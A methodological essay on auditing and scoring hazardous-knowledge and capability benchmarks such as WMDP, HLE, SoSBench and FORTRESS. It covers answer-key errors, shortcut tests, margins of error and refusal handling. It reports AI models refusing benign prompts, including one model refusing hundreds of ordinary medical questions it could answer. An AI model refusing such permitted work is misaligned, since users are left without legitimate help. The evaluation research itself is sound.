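Several teams have audited Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions on subjects from mathematics to classics. CAIS, the company Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors built it and describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They banned content about weapons of mass destruction, but as with WMDP, specialists wrote questions with a single correct answer.

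*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, checked the exam's chemistry and biology questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason about physics, closely reviews 99 physics questions. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the whole set.

| Audit | Questions | Method | Result |
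|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, reported by Ríos | 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology | An AI search tool and experts compared the answers with published research | About 30% contradicted, 50% supported, 20% open to interpretation |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 text-only physics questions that need several steps of reasoning | Close manual review | 16 answers incorrect or physically meaningless |
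| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Outside experts, repeated answers from models, and a final decision by in-house experts | 668 passed unchanged, 1,143 repaired, 689 still uncertain |

These figures count different things. The third audit's 73% includes questions that Zhai and colleagues repaired only because of a fault in the written solution, which isn't used in marking, so it is not the share of wrong answers. The rate also depends on how many reviewers must object before a question is counted. When HLE's builders had experts review a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions again, they found disagreement with about 18% of the answers. Counting every question with at least one dissenting reviewer would have raised this to 25%.

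Even the 16% in physics is a lot. If a key has that many errors, a model that knows everything will score about 84%.

HLE accepted a question only if leading models failed it, which probably made wrong answer keys more common. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and a strong model correctly answers 760 of the other 950. The filter discards those 760 and keeps the remaining 190. It also keeps all 50 faulty questions, because the model's answers don't match the wrong keys, so the share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

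Applying HLE's error rates to WMDP would therefore be a mistake, because Li and colleagues describe no such selection for WMDP. GPT-4's high score on WMDP's biology questions also suggests a lower error rate among those questions, since a knowledgeable model would rarely choose an answer that was wrongly marked correct.

Ambiguous questions are harder to count because some could also be classed as wrong. The physics reviewers dropped three clearly ambiguous questions about imaginary universes whose rules were too loose to give a single answer. A computing question that Zhai and colleagues reviewed is a less clear case. It concerned a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece, and asked how often the second model accepts the draft if both are the same model. The original answer was "less than always", because real chips introduce tiny numerical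 differences. Zhai and colleagues classed this as incorrect and changed it to "always", which is correct in theory. But the original answer could be true of real hardware, so the question was arguably ambiguous.

Correcting questions can change scores considerably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on the questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues had corrected, and from 33% to 43% on the full set. None of the seven models in their main results overtook another on the full set, but GPT-5.2's gap behind Gemini 3 Pro shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. Some of the rise may be circular, since the auditors used models' answers to help find faults and propose corrections.

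### Answering the questions again

It is better to have experts answer the questions with the answer key hidden and compare the results afterwards, because an expert who sees the key first may go along with it. If the experts agree with one another but not with the key, the key is probably wrong. If they disagree among themselves, the question may be ambiguous.

*HEART-Bench* (2026) tests whether models make decisions that fit a given character, but its method for checking questions would also work for a science test. Three experts who had not helped to build the set each answered 176 questions without seeing the key. All three chose the official answer on 157 questions (89%), and two of the three chose it on the other 19. A fourth expert reviewed those 19 and kept them all, but this step is less convincing than the rest because the fourth expert knew the official answers.

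The method is expensive. Three independent answers to every WMDP question would mean 11,004 expert answers, and few people are qualified to give them.

Checking only the questions that strong models consistently miss takes less work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, used 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams. The researchers checked every question that no model or only one model had answered correctly. They found two questions with wrong answer keys, both from a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. One key listed sampling methods in the wrong order. The other questions with very low scores were difficult, depended on an image or referred to another question that the models hadn't been given.

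In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of mathematics questions, the original authors also rechecked every question that no model had solved, so they could have repeated their own mistakes. But all the contributors had already seen one another's questions and the models' solutions, and the discussions that followed led to corrections, some of them major. Several authors had found errors even earlier, when they had to write out a full solution.

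Reviewing only the questions that models get wrong leaves some wrong answer keys in place. If a key reflects a popular misconception that models also reproduce, they will score well on the question and nobody will check it. The corrections also tend to raise models' scores, because reviewers look only where models did badly. On a test of hazardous knowledge, reviewers would need to set refusals aside first, since scores alone don't distinguish a question that every model refuses from one with a wrong key.

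### Guessing from the options alone

The choices-only test checks for shortcuts by having a model pick an answer from the options without seeing the question. If the options contain no useful clues, the model should do no better than the 25% expected from guessing.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran this test on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions in *Deep Ignorance*. They had trained models on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology, and wanted to know whether the models' remaining correct answers came from knowledge or guesswork. Without seeing the questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends before WMDP's release, so its score is unlikely to come from memorised questions.

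O'Brien and colleagues removed a question only if all three models chose the right option without seeing the question. This removed 405 questions (31.8%) and left 868, which they call WMDP-Bio Robust. Luck can't explain this many, since three models guessing at random would all be right on only about 20 questions.

The rule keeps questions that only one or two of the models guessed correctly, but the published figures imply that the three models scored only about 34%, 29% and 27% on the remaining 868 questions when shown just the answer choices. Removing questions that all three got right was bound to lower these scores, so the low scores don't show that the remaining questions are free of clues.

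O'Brien and colleagues then gave their own models the full questions, with these results:

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 removed questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Weaker filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |
| Stronger filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |

The unfiltered model scored 30 points higher on the removed questions than on the others. O'Brien and colleagues take this as confirmation that WMDP has many exploitable clues. But the removed questions may also be easier, and the filtered models' results suggest that these questions test some knowledge. With the stronger filter, accuracy fell by 24 points on the removed questions and by less than 9 on the rest. If the removed questions needed only general test-taking tricks, taking biology out of the training data should not have lowered accuracy on them so much.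 Some of the difference is probably because accuracy on the remaining questions started closer to 25%, the score expected from guessing, and so had less room to fall.

Another way to deal with shortcuts is to show the options separately. O'Brien and colleagues also made a version in which the model is given the question followed by one possible answer at a time, and the answer with the highest probability, adjusted for length, counts as the model's choice. They left out 197 questions that don't work in this form, such as those with an option like "both A and C".

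The choices-only test also misses questions whose wording contains a clue to the answer. It would not catch the Sydney tram question, because the model is given only the four city names.

The length of an option can reveal the correct answer. A writer may add detail to the correct option to make it strictly true, and a model can learn to pick the longest. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, looked for this in WMDP's cybersecurity questions. They made a model unlearn certain facts, then retrained it on different ones to see whether the first set came back. Accuracy rose on 21 questions, and the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of these, compared with 14% of the other 7 questions.

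The comparison covers only 28 questions (11 out of 21 against 1 out of 7). If length made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still appear about 9% of the time. The result is a reason to measure option lengths across the whole set, but it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Zong and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by requiring the four options in each question to be roughly equal in length.

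### When guessing takes knowledge

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) argue in *BenchMarker* that a high choices-only score can exaggerate the number of shortcuts. In their example, the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink listed, which would be a real shortcut. But if it infers that the question is probably about recycling and picks the can because it knows that cans are recyclable, it has more or less answered the original question.

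Their tool tries to distinguish shortcuts from correct answers that models reach by inferring the question. It gives GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only the answer options, and each model chooses an answer and then guesses the question. A model judge compares the guessed question with the real one. The tool reports a shortcut only if the models chose correctly and the guessed question does not match. It uses a majority vote to reduce the effect of any one model.

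On some test sets, models can answer far more questions from the options alone than the tool classes as having shortcuts. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models could answer 83% of the questions this way, but the tool classed only 6% as having shortcuts. Removing the questions with shortcuts from 12 test sets did not change the ranking of ten models.

To check the judge, Balepur and colleagues compared its decisions with human labels on 271 questions. The best judge, GPT-5, agreed with the labels 82% of the time. A judge that always answered "no shortcut" would have agreed 64% of the time, so GPT-5 is useful but makes a fair number of mistakes.

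The models guess the question after choosing an answer, so a model could pick the can because it is the odd one out and only then come up with a question about recycling. A matching question therefore shows only that the model could have reasoned its way to the answer.

Still, the objection probably applies to some of the 405 questions that O'Brien and colleagues removed. Their rule removes a question whether a model answers it by picking the odd one out or by using knowledge of biology to reconstruct the question, and WMDP is supposed to detect that kind of knowledge. Removing every question that models can answer from the options could therefore discard good questions and make the set harder without making it cleaner. O'Brien and colleagues report scores for the full set and both parts, which avoids having to settle this for each question.

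### Repairing or deleting

Deleting a faulty question makes the set smaller, but repairing it can add new faults. MMLU-Redux, a revision of the widely used general-knowledge test MMLU, corrected official answers, and ten models averaged 81% accuracy on it, compared with 79% on the original. For MMLU-Pro, another revision, language models wrote extra options that were meant to be wrong. These made the test harder, but some of them were correct. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. In one question about how much an atomic number changes, the official answer was "zero", and an added option was "does not change".

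Models aren't yet reliable at fixing flawed questions either. Balepur and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to correct questions from TruthfulQA, giving it a list of the writing errors in each. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the questions gained a new error.

Writing errors, such as unclear wording and implausible wrong options, may affect model comparisons more than shortcuts do. When Balepur and colleagues removed questions with two or more writing errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first among the ten models, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Removing the same number of questions at random moved each of these two models by only one place. Models detected writing errors less reliably than they detected shortcuts, so the exact changes in rank are somewhat uncertain.

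### Why WMDP became smaller

WMDP has shrunk from 4,157 questions to 3,668 since Li and colleagues announced it, mostly for reasons unrelated to wrong answer keys or guessing. In a note dated April 23, 2024, they explain that they removed some cybersecurity questions because their excessive length made it awkward to run many questions through a model at once. They also removed some biology questions that weren't dual-use enough, after people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI raised the issue. They kept other questions but corrected the formatting.

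The cuts removed 247 biology questions, 238 cybersecurity questions and 4 chemistry questions. The note doesn't include a reason for the chemistry cuts. The biology cuts affect what the test measures, since a model would have earned marks for knowledge that isn't hazardous by answering questions on ordinary biology.

An earlier correction, on March 8, addressed a possible shortcut in the cybersecurity questions, whose answer options had not been in a properly random order. If the correct answer appears under one letter too often, a model that tends to choose that letter gets extra marks.

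Both versions have the same name, so a score labelled only "WMDP" could come from either. The difference matters most in biology, where 16% of the original questions were removed.

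## Deciding how many questions are needed

Deleting faulty questions makes a test shorter, and scores on a shorter test depend more on luck. A pupil who knows half of the world's capital cities could easily score 30% or 70% on a quiz about 10 of them, but would probably score between 40% and 60% on a quiz about 100.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the same reasoning to language models. It treats the questions in a test set as a random draw from a much larger pool that the builders could have written, so the score estimates how the model would do on the whole pool. This is an approximation, because nobody draws hazardous-knowledge questions at random. It also covers only the error from which questions happened to be chosen. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, adding more questions of the same quality won't reduce the error that causes.

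### The margin of error on one score

For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error of a percentage score is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of questions and p is the fraction the model answered correctly, so a score of 64.7% gives p = 0.647. The fraction it got wrong is 1 − p. The product p(1 − p) reflects how much the results vary from question to question. It is largest, at 0.25, when the model gets half the questions right, and shrinks towards zero as the score approaches 0% or 100%.

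Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error. If someone drew many sets of questions from the pool and added and subtracted this margin from the model's score on each set, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the model's score on the whole pool.

GPT-4 scored 64.7% on the 408 chemistry questions in WMDP. Multiplying 0.647 by 0.353 gives 0.228, dividing by 408 gives 0.00056, and the square root is 0.0237, or about 2.4 percentage points. The 95% margin is therefore about 4.6 points, which puts the score on the whole pool somewhere between 60% and 69%. The same calculation gives these margins for other scores that Li and colleagues published, and for WMDP's smallest cybersecurity category if a model got half of it right:

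| Questions | Number | Score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 55.3% (GPT-4) | 2.2 points |
| Biology | 1,273 | 82.2% (GPT-4) | 2.1 points |
| Chemistry | 408 | 64.7% (GPT-4) | 4.6 points |
| Gathering information about a target | 20 | 50% (illustration) | 22 points |

Biology has a slightly smaller margin than cybersecurity despite having fewer questions, because GPT-4's biology score is further from 50%. The 20-question category is close to useless on its own. A model that scored 50% on it might have a true accuracy of 28%, which is hardly better than guessing, or of 72%.

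Published margins of error don't all use the same confidence level. Jiang and colleagues give GPT-4.1's rate of policy-violating replies on SoSBench as 50.3%, plus or minus 1.5 points, but this is a 90% margin. The 95% margin would be 1.8 points.

### Working back from the margin

A builder can turn the formula around to find out how many questions a given margin requires:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

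Here, m is the desired margin, written as a fraction. A margin of 3 points at p = 0.5 requires 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0009, or about 1,070 questions. Builders rarely know the scores in advance, so 0.5 is the safe assumption.

| Wanted 95% margin | Questions needed at a score of 50% | Questions needed at a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 | 35 |
| 5 points | 385 | 139 |
| 3 points | 1,068 | 385 |
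| 2 points | 2,401 | 865 |
| 1 point | 9,604 | 3,458 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions, so precision soon becomes expensive. Each category that gets its own score also needs enough questions to meet the chosen margin. WMDP has 22 categories, and estimating the score for each to within 5 points would take 8,470 questions, more than twice as many as the whole set contains. At WMDP's average of about $55 per question, they would cost roughly $466,000. Estimating scores for only the three fields to the same precision would take 1,155 questions.

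### Comparing two models

Most readers want to know which of two models scored higher. If the models answered separate samples of questions, one may have had the easier sample. Giving both models the same questions removes much of this problem, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other.

For example, suppose models A and B both answer the same 1,000 geography questions. A scores 70% and B scores 67%, and their results overlap like this:

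| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 580 | 120 |
| **A wrong** | 90 | 210 |

The two models were both right or both wrong on 790 questions. Of the other 210, only A answered 120 correctly and only B answered 90 correctly. The difference per question is 1, 0 or −1, and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.21 − 0.03², or 0.209. Dividing the variance by the 1,000 questions and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.45 percentage points, and so a 95% margin of 2.8 points. A's lead of 3 points is slightly larger than chance would normally produce.

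Someone who had only the two percentages would have to treat them as separate samples. The standard errors are 1.45 and 1.49 points, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 2.08, so the margin would be 4.1 points and the same lead would be inconclusive.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured this effect on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most tests, when two models had similar scores, the standard error of the difference between them was about the same as the standard error of one model's score, as it is in the geography example. Readers can use this as a rough check when a paper reports only percentages. In WMDP chemistry, GPT-4 led Yi-34B by 6.1 points (64.7% to 58.6%). Treating the scores as separate samples gives a margin of 6.7 points, but Wang's rule suggests about 4.7, so the lead is probably real.

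An exact calculation needs every model's result on every question. Wang recommends that people who run leaderboards publish these results. This also seems like good advice for builders of hazardous-knowledge tests, as long as the files identify the questions only by number. The margin is suited to one comparison chosen in advance. When dozens of models are compared, some false differences will appear by chance.

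### Planning to detect a gap

A builder who wants to detect a 3-point gap needs more questions than a 3-point margin requires. If the true gap is exactly as large as the margin, the measured gap will fall short of it about half the time. Miller's formula allows for this:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

V is the variance of the per-question difference, and d is the true gap. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists.

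Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap between two models takes 969 questions, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. The calculation uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference between the models' scores, but the correct value is 1/12, because each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and the correlation between the models is 0.5. Correcting this reduces the number of questions to about 727.

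Even so, 1,000 questions is probably too few for a gap this small. Miller's example assumes that the models' answers contain no randomness and that each question gets a graded score instead of being marked right or wrong. With one right-or-wrong answer per question and scores near 50%, V is about 0.25 under Wang's rule, and the formula gives about 2,180 questions. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about 785. WMDP's 408 chemistry questions could reliably detect only gaps of about 7 points or more.

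### Asking the same question several times

A language model may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the error this adds to the model's score. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, taking two answers per question instead of one cut the variance of the score by a third, and taking four cut it by half. More repeats could cut it by at most two thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions.

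Asking each question repeatedly helps more when two models answer the same questions. For models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, Wang reports that the smallest significant gap is 11 points if the models' results are treated as separate samples, 8 points if the results are paired by question, and 2 to 4 points if they are paired and averaged over many answers to each question.

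Repeating questions doesn't always work. For the open models tested on WMDP, Li and colleagues took the most probable of the four letters as the answer, so repeating a question would produce the same letter. Wang's data also come only from tests of whether answers are correct. Refusals may behave differently, so anyone building a safeguard test should check this on a few prompts before relying on repeats.

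### Questions that share a source

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent, but in many test sets they are not. For example, a set of 1,000 geography questions might contain ten questions about each of 100 towns. A model that has never learned about a town will probably get most of the ten questions about it wrong. If a model always got all ten questions about a town right or all ten wrong, the set would provide no more information than 100 questions, and the margin at a score of 50% would be 9.8 points instead of 3.1.

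Real sets fall somewhere between these extremes. Miller's correction, called a clustered standard error, takes every pair of questions from the same group and multiplies together how far each result lies from the average score. If questions in a group tend to be right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive, and adding them increases the standard error. Miller used it on Anthropic models' results from two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, which have several questions per passage, and from MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages. Squaring the ratio of the two standard errors shows roughly how many independent questions each set is worth:

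| Test | Questions | Groups | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error | Worth in independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | About 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | About 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | About 2,900 |

RACE-H has less than half as many questions as DROP, but its effective size is nearly three times as large.

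SoSBench probably has the same weakness, since many of its prompts share a substance or a template. Jiang and colleagues calculated their margins as if all 3,000 prompts were independent, so the true margins are probably wider. Estimating how much wider would require the result, template and original term for each prompt. SciHazard could be affected too, since it combines each substance with several obstacles and stages.

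In FORTRESS, Knight and colleagues grade each reply with 4 to 7 yes-or-no questions, which gives at least 2,000 judgements for 500 prompts. Judgements on the same reply are closely related, so the sample size is still 500. Each prompt gets a score between 0 and 100. For scores like this, Miller recommends calculating the variance from the scores themselves, because p(1 − p), the formula for yes-or-no results, would overstate it.

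Clustered standard errors work poorly when there are few groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small test sets with known true accuracy. Neither the simple nor the clustered formula produced ranges that contained the true accuracy as often as they should. A Bayesian model that accounted for the grouping did. Such a model starts with a range of possible accuracies and updates it with the results. It is easier to avoid the problem when writing the questions. One question from each of 100 sources gives more information about accuracy than ten from each of ten sources.

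### Reduced test sets

Running a large set on many models is expensive, so some builders also publish a smaller version. SoSBench-Lite consists of 300 prompts that Jiang and colleagues drew at random from the full 3,000, with 50 from each field. Models' scores on the two versions had a Pearson correlation of 0.997, where 1 would mean they lay exactly on a straight line. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.990.

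Correlations this high are about what a random draw of 300 prompts should produce when the models differ so much. In the main comparison, overall rates of policy-violating replies ranged from 10.6% to 87.8%, while the margin of error on 300 prompts is at most 5.7 points, or somewhat more if the prompts are related. Errors of this size won't make a very cautious model look like a very permissive one, but they can easily reverse the order of models with similar rates. For example, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B had rates of 79.8%, 79.9% and 80.3% on the full set, and each would have a margin of about 4.5 points on 300 prompts.

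The smaller set is even less reliable for single fields, because the margin of error on 50 prompts is up to 14 points. Jiang and colleagues report baseline results for o4-mini on SoSBench-Lite in two separate experiments. Its overall rates were 23% and 25%, but its rates in medicine were 20% and 36%. Both experiments used the same prompts, so the gap must come from the model's replies or the grading. A different draw of 50 prompts would add more variation.

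A high correlation also doesn't mean that the scores are equal, since it would stay the same if every score on the smaller set were 5 points too low. On the full set, o4-mini's overall rate was 31%. A change in grading may explain part of the difference from its rate on the smaller set, but a builder should still avoid ranking scores from the two versions together.

Later studies of other tests found a similar pattern. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a 40-task version of a teamwork test, selected to reproduce the full test's scores. The rank correlation between the two versions across 25 entries was 0.99. Kendall's tau, a stricter measure, was 0.94, which means about 3% of pairs (9 of 300) changed order. In a separate check, random selections of 40 tasks had a tau of 0.88, which means about 6% of pairs changed order. Careful selection therefore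 improved the ranking only slightly.

*Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026) compared five subsets at each size, using three models and two test sets. The average result from the smallest subsets could still look close to the full result, but in all 18 comparisons, results varied more between subsets at the smallest size than at half size. Someone using a reduced set has only one subset, so they can't rely on the average being close.

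*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, recommends leaving a comparison unresolved if the sample is too small to settle it. If small changes to the subset of questions alter the ranking, it advises collecting more results, keeping the full set, or repairing it first. For a hazardous-knowledge test, it is sensible to sort models into broad groups with the subset, then run the full set on any that are close together.

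### Rare events

DeepSeek-R1 refused 3 of the 500 harmless prompts in FORTRESS, or 0.6%. (The 0.06 in the paper's abstract must be a misprint, because even one refusal in 500 would be 0.2%.) The simple formula gives a margin of 0.68 percentage points, so the range runs from −0.08% to 1.28%, but a refusal rate can't be negative.

The formula fails because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which is a poor estimate of the true rate when there are so few refusals. The problem is worse when there are none. DeepSeek-R1 refused none of the 180 harmless prompts about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, so the formula gives a margin of exactly zero, even though 180 prompts are too few to rule out occasional refusals.

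Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from that possible true rate. It runs from 0.2% to 1.7% for 3 refusals in 500, and from 0% to 2.1% for none in 180. Both ranges are more believable, and common statistical software includes the method.

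Miller considers the simple formula adequate for tests with many questions, and the two papers disagree mostly about small tests. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They argue for using the better intervals at every size, since these take almost no extra effort and nobody can say exactly when a sample is large enough for the simple formula. For Claude-3.5-Sonnet, which refused 109 of the 500 harmless prompts, the choice of interval hardly matters.

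Even with a suitable interval, three refusals are weak evidence. Llama 3.1 70B refused 6 of the same 500 prompts, twice as many as DeepSeek-R1. If each of the nine refusals were equally likely to come from either model, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would happen about half the time. If the models answered separate samples, a builder would need roughly 4,700 prompts for each to have an 80% chance of distinguishing true refusal rates of 0.5% and 1%. With only a few hundred prompts, it is better to publish the count next to the percentage, so that readers can see how few refusals the ranking depends on.

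## Scoring the answers

Margins of error don't account for marking mistakes. Even in a multiple-choice test, two reasonable marking rules can give the same model very different scores. Free-text answers are harder to mark because the marker also has to decide how much a reply would help an attacker.

### Reading a multiple-choice answer

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, first calculating a probability for every token that could come next. For WMDP, Li and colleagues took the most probable of the four letters at the point where the answer should start as the model's answer. Other test builders let the model write its reply and then look for the letter in the text.

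Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters is fast and always produces a letter, but the model might never have written that letter. For example, a model that is about to refuse might give a 90% probability to "I", the start of "I can't help with that", 4% to A, and 2% each to B, C and D. The program would record A and miss the refusal.

*Look at the Text* (2024) scored four small chat models on the general-knowledge test MMLU, first from their probabilities and then from their written answers. Gemma-7b-Inst got 30.2% and 50.8%, Llama2-7b-Chat got 34.9% and 43.1%, and Mistral-7b-Inst's two scores were nearly the same. *My Answer is C* (2024) warns that the probabilities are especially unreliable when a sensitive topic makes refusal likely, as it often does in a test of hazardous knowledge. The models tested are old, and the gap may be smaller for newer ones. Still, a builder shouldn't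 rank a score from probabilities against one from written answers.

Epifantsev and colleagues took the most probable of all tokens and counted a refusal if it wasn't one of the four answer letters. Even with this rule, their two models almost never refused WMDP's multiple-choice questions.

### Refusals as a third outcome

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses the other 30, its score depends on how the marker treats refusals. Counting them as wrong gives 60%, and leaving them out gives 86% (60 out of 70).

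Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the share of questions the model could answer correctly. If it had answered the 30 questions it refused, it could have scored anywhere from 60% to 90%. The 86% is accurate only if the model would be right as often on the questions it refused as on the ones it answered. That is doubtful in a hazardous-knowledge test, where the model probably refuses most often on the most sensitive topics.

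Some builders deliberately count refusals as wrong. *JMed48k* (2026), a test based on Japanese medical licensing exams, does so to score every model on the same number of questions and to stop models from gaining by skipping hard ones. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of biology and chemistry knowledge, gives no credit for wrong, empty or unreadable replies. This suits *FUSE*, which measures what a user can get from a model by asking directly, but it suits WMDP's purpose less well, because a model may refuse questions it could answer.

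The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, tested four models on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Claude Fable 5 refused 222 of them. With refusals counted as wrong, it came last:

| Model | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|
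| Claude Fable 5 | 79.7% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.0% | About the same (0.4% refused) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.3% | About the same (0.2% refused) |

The other three models all got 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong right, so difficulty was not the main reason for its refusals. But its first place in the right-hand column is uncertain, because its lead over GPT-5 is well within the margin of error and the two scores cover different questions. Basic science accounted for 92.3% of the questions Fable 5 refused and only 45.1% of those it answered. Comparing all four models on the 1,051 questions that Fable 5 answered would be fairer.

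Neither rule works when a model refuses enough of the questions. On RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases and gave only six usable answers. Okonkwo and colleagues report that its first suggestion was correct 0.36% of the time and describe this as a result from six responses, but it must be 4 out of all 1,122 cases. Four out of six would be 67%, with a 95% range of roughly 30% to 90%, so the only useful finding is the number of refusals.

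The report on a capability test should therefore give the numbers of correct, wrong, refused and unreadable answers for each model. Readers can then apply whichever scoring rule fits their question. Developers can also test a version of the model without its safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for reporting results from both before and after a company adds safeguards. Outside researchers rarely have access to the earlier version, so they usually can't tell whether the model could have correctly answered the questions it refused.

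### Why searching for "sorry" fails

Early safety tests counted refusals in free text by searching for stock phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This method is easy to run, but Knight and colleagues point out that a model may refuse in its first paragraph and then do what the user asked in the second. The search can also mistake a helpful reply for a refusal, as with "Sorry to hear that your cake sank. Try leaving the oven door closed". It also misses refusals that contain none of the stock phrases, such as "Let's talk about something else".

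A scoring program that treats every reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer would also count empty replies as help. In FUSE, Claude Opus 4.5 gave written refusals to 3.5% of the requests in the harm test and empty replies to another 19.5%. Jin and colleagues attribute the empty replies largely to filters outside the model.

A program that recognises empty replies still needs a rule for scoring them. FUSE scores each model from 0 to 100 by multiplying the share of requests it answers by the average harmfulness of its answers. If empty replies count as safe, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 58.27, the lowest and so the best of 12 models. If they count as answers of average harmfulness, it scores 73.02, behind GPT-5.5 at 66.27. The lower score reflects what users of the service receive today, and the higher score is closer to what they might receive if the company switched off the filter.

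For SciHazard, Li and colleagues first check each reply for stock refusal phrases. If a reply contains one, a model judge checks whether the rest has any real substance, and the reply counts as a refusal only if it has none. This procedure matched the human labels on 498 of 500 replies, many of them borderline. It still misses refusals that use none of the stock phrases. These count as answers, and SciHazard's formula gives them some harm points even if they contain nothing useful.

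### Rubrics and panels of judges

Scoring has to go beyond detecting refusals, because two replies that both answer a request can differ greatly in how much they help. A model judge can grade this difference, but a vague instruction such as "rate the harm from 1 to 5" leaves harm undefined. A rubric breaks the grade into smaller questions, such as whether a reply to a request for a cake recipe gives the oven temperature, the baking time and the amount of flour.

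The experts who wrote FORTRESS's prompts also wrote a rubric of 4 to 7 yes-or-no criteria for each one. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each grade the reply against the rubric, and the majority answer on each criterion counts. The reply's risk score is the percentage of criteria with a yes, so a reply that meets three of five criteria scores 60. The tested model's overall score is the average across all prompts.

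This treats every criterion as equally serious. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a Korean and English extension of the set, instead weights each criterion from 1 to 3 according to its danger. If a rubric has three criteria, weighted 1, 2 and 3, a reply that meets only the two milder ones scores 3 out of 6, or 50%, where equal weights would give 67%. Weighting makes sense, but it adds another judgement that people can dispute. When two annotators sorted 97 criteria into the types of harm that determine the weights, they agreed only moderately.

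Knight and colleagues compared their judges' answers with human ones. Precision is the share of a judge's yes answers that people agreed with, and recall is the share of the human yes answers that the judge also gave:

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89.75% | 96.27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.90% | 91.19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.42% | 91.42% |
| Majority vote | 92.03% | 93.94% |

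The judge o3 misses few positives but gives too many false positives, and the panel's vote corrects some of them. The overall gain is tiny, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92.98% for the panel and 92.90% for o3 alone. The better reason to use judges from three developers is to limit the influence of any one judge's preferences.

The panel agreed with people 89% of the time. Together with the panel's precision and recall, this implies that people had answered yes to about 77% of the criteria, so a judge that always said yes would have agreed with them 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The published figures imply a kappa of about 0.68, which is good but less impressive than the raw agreement rate.

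They also imply that the panel answered yes to about 27% of the criteria that people had answered no. This error rate must be lower for some kinds of reply, because otherwise no model could score below about 27, and Claude-3.5-Sonnet scored 14.09. The panel is probably accurate on plain refusals and makes most of these errors on replies that help a little. Models that often give partial answers may therefore look riskier than they are.

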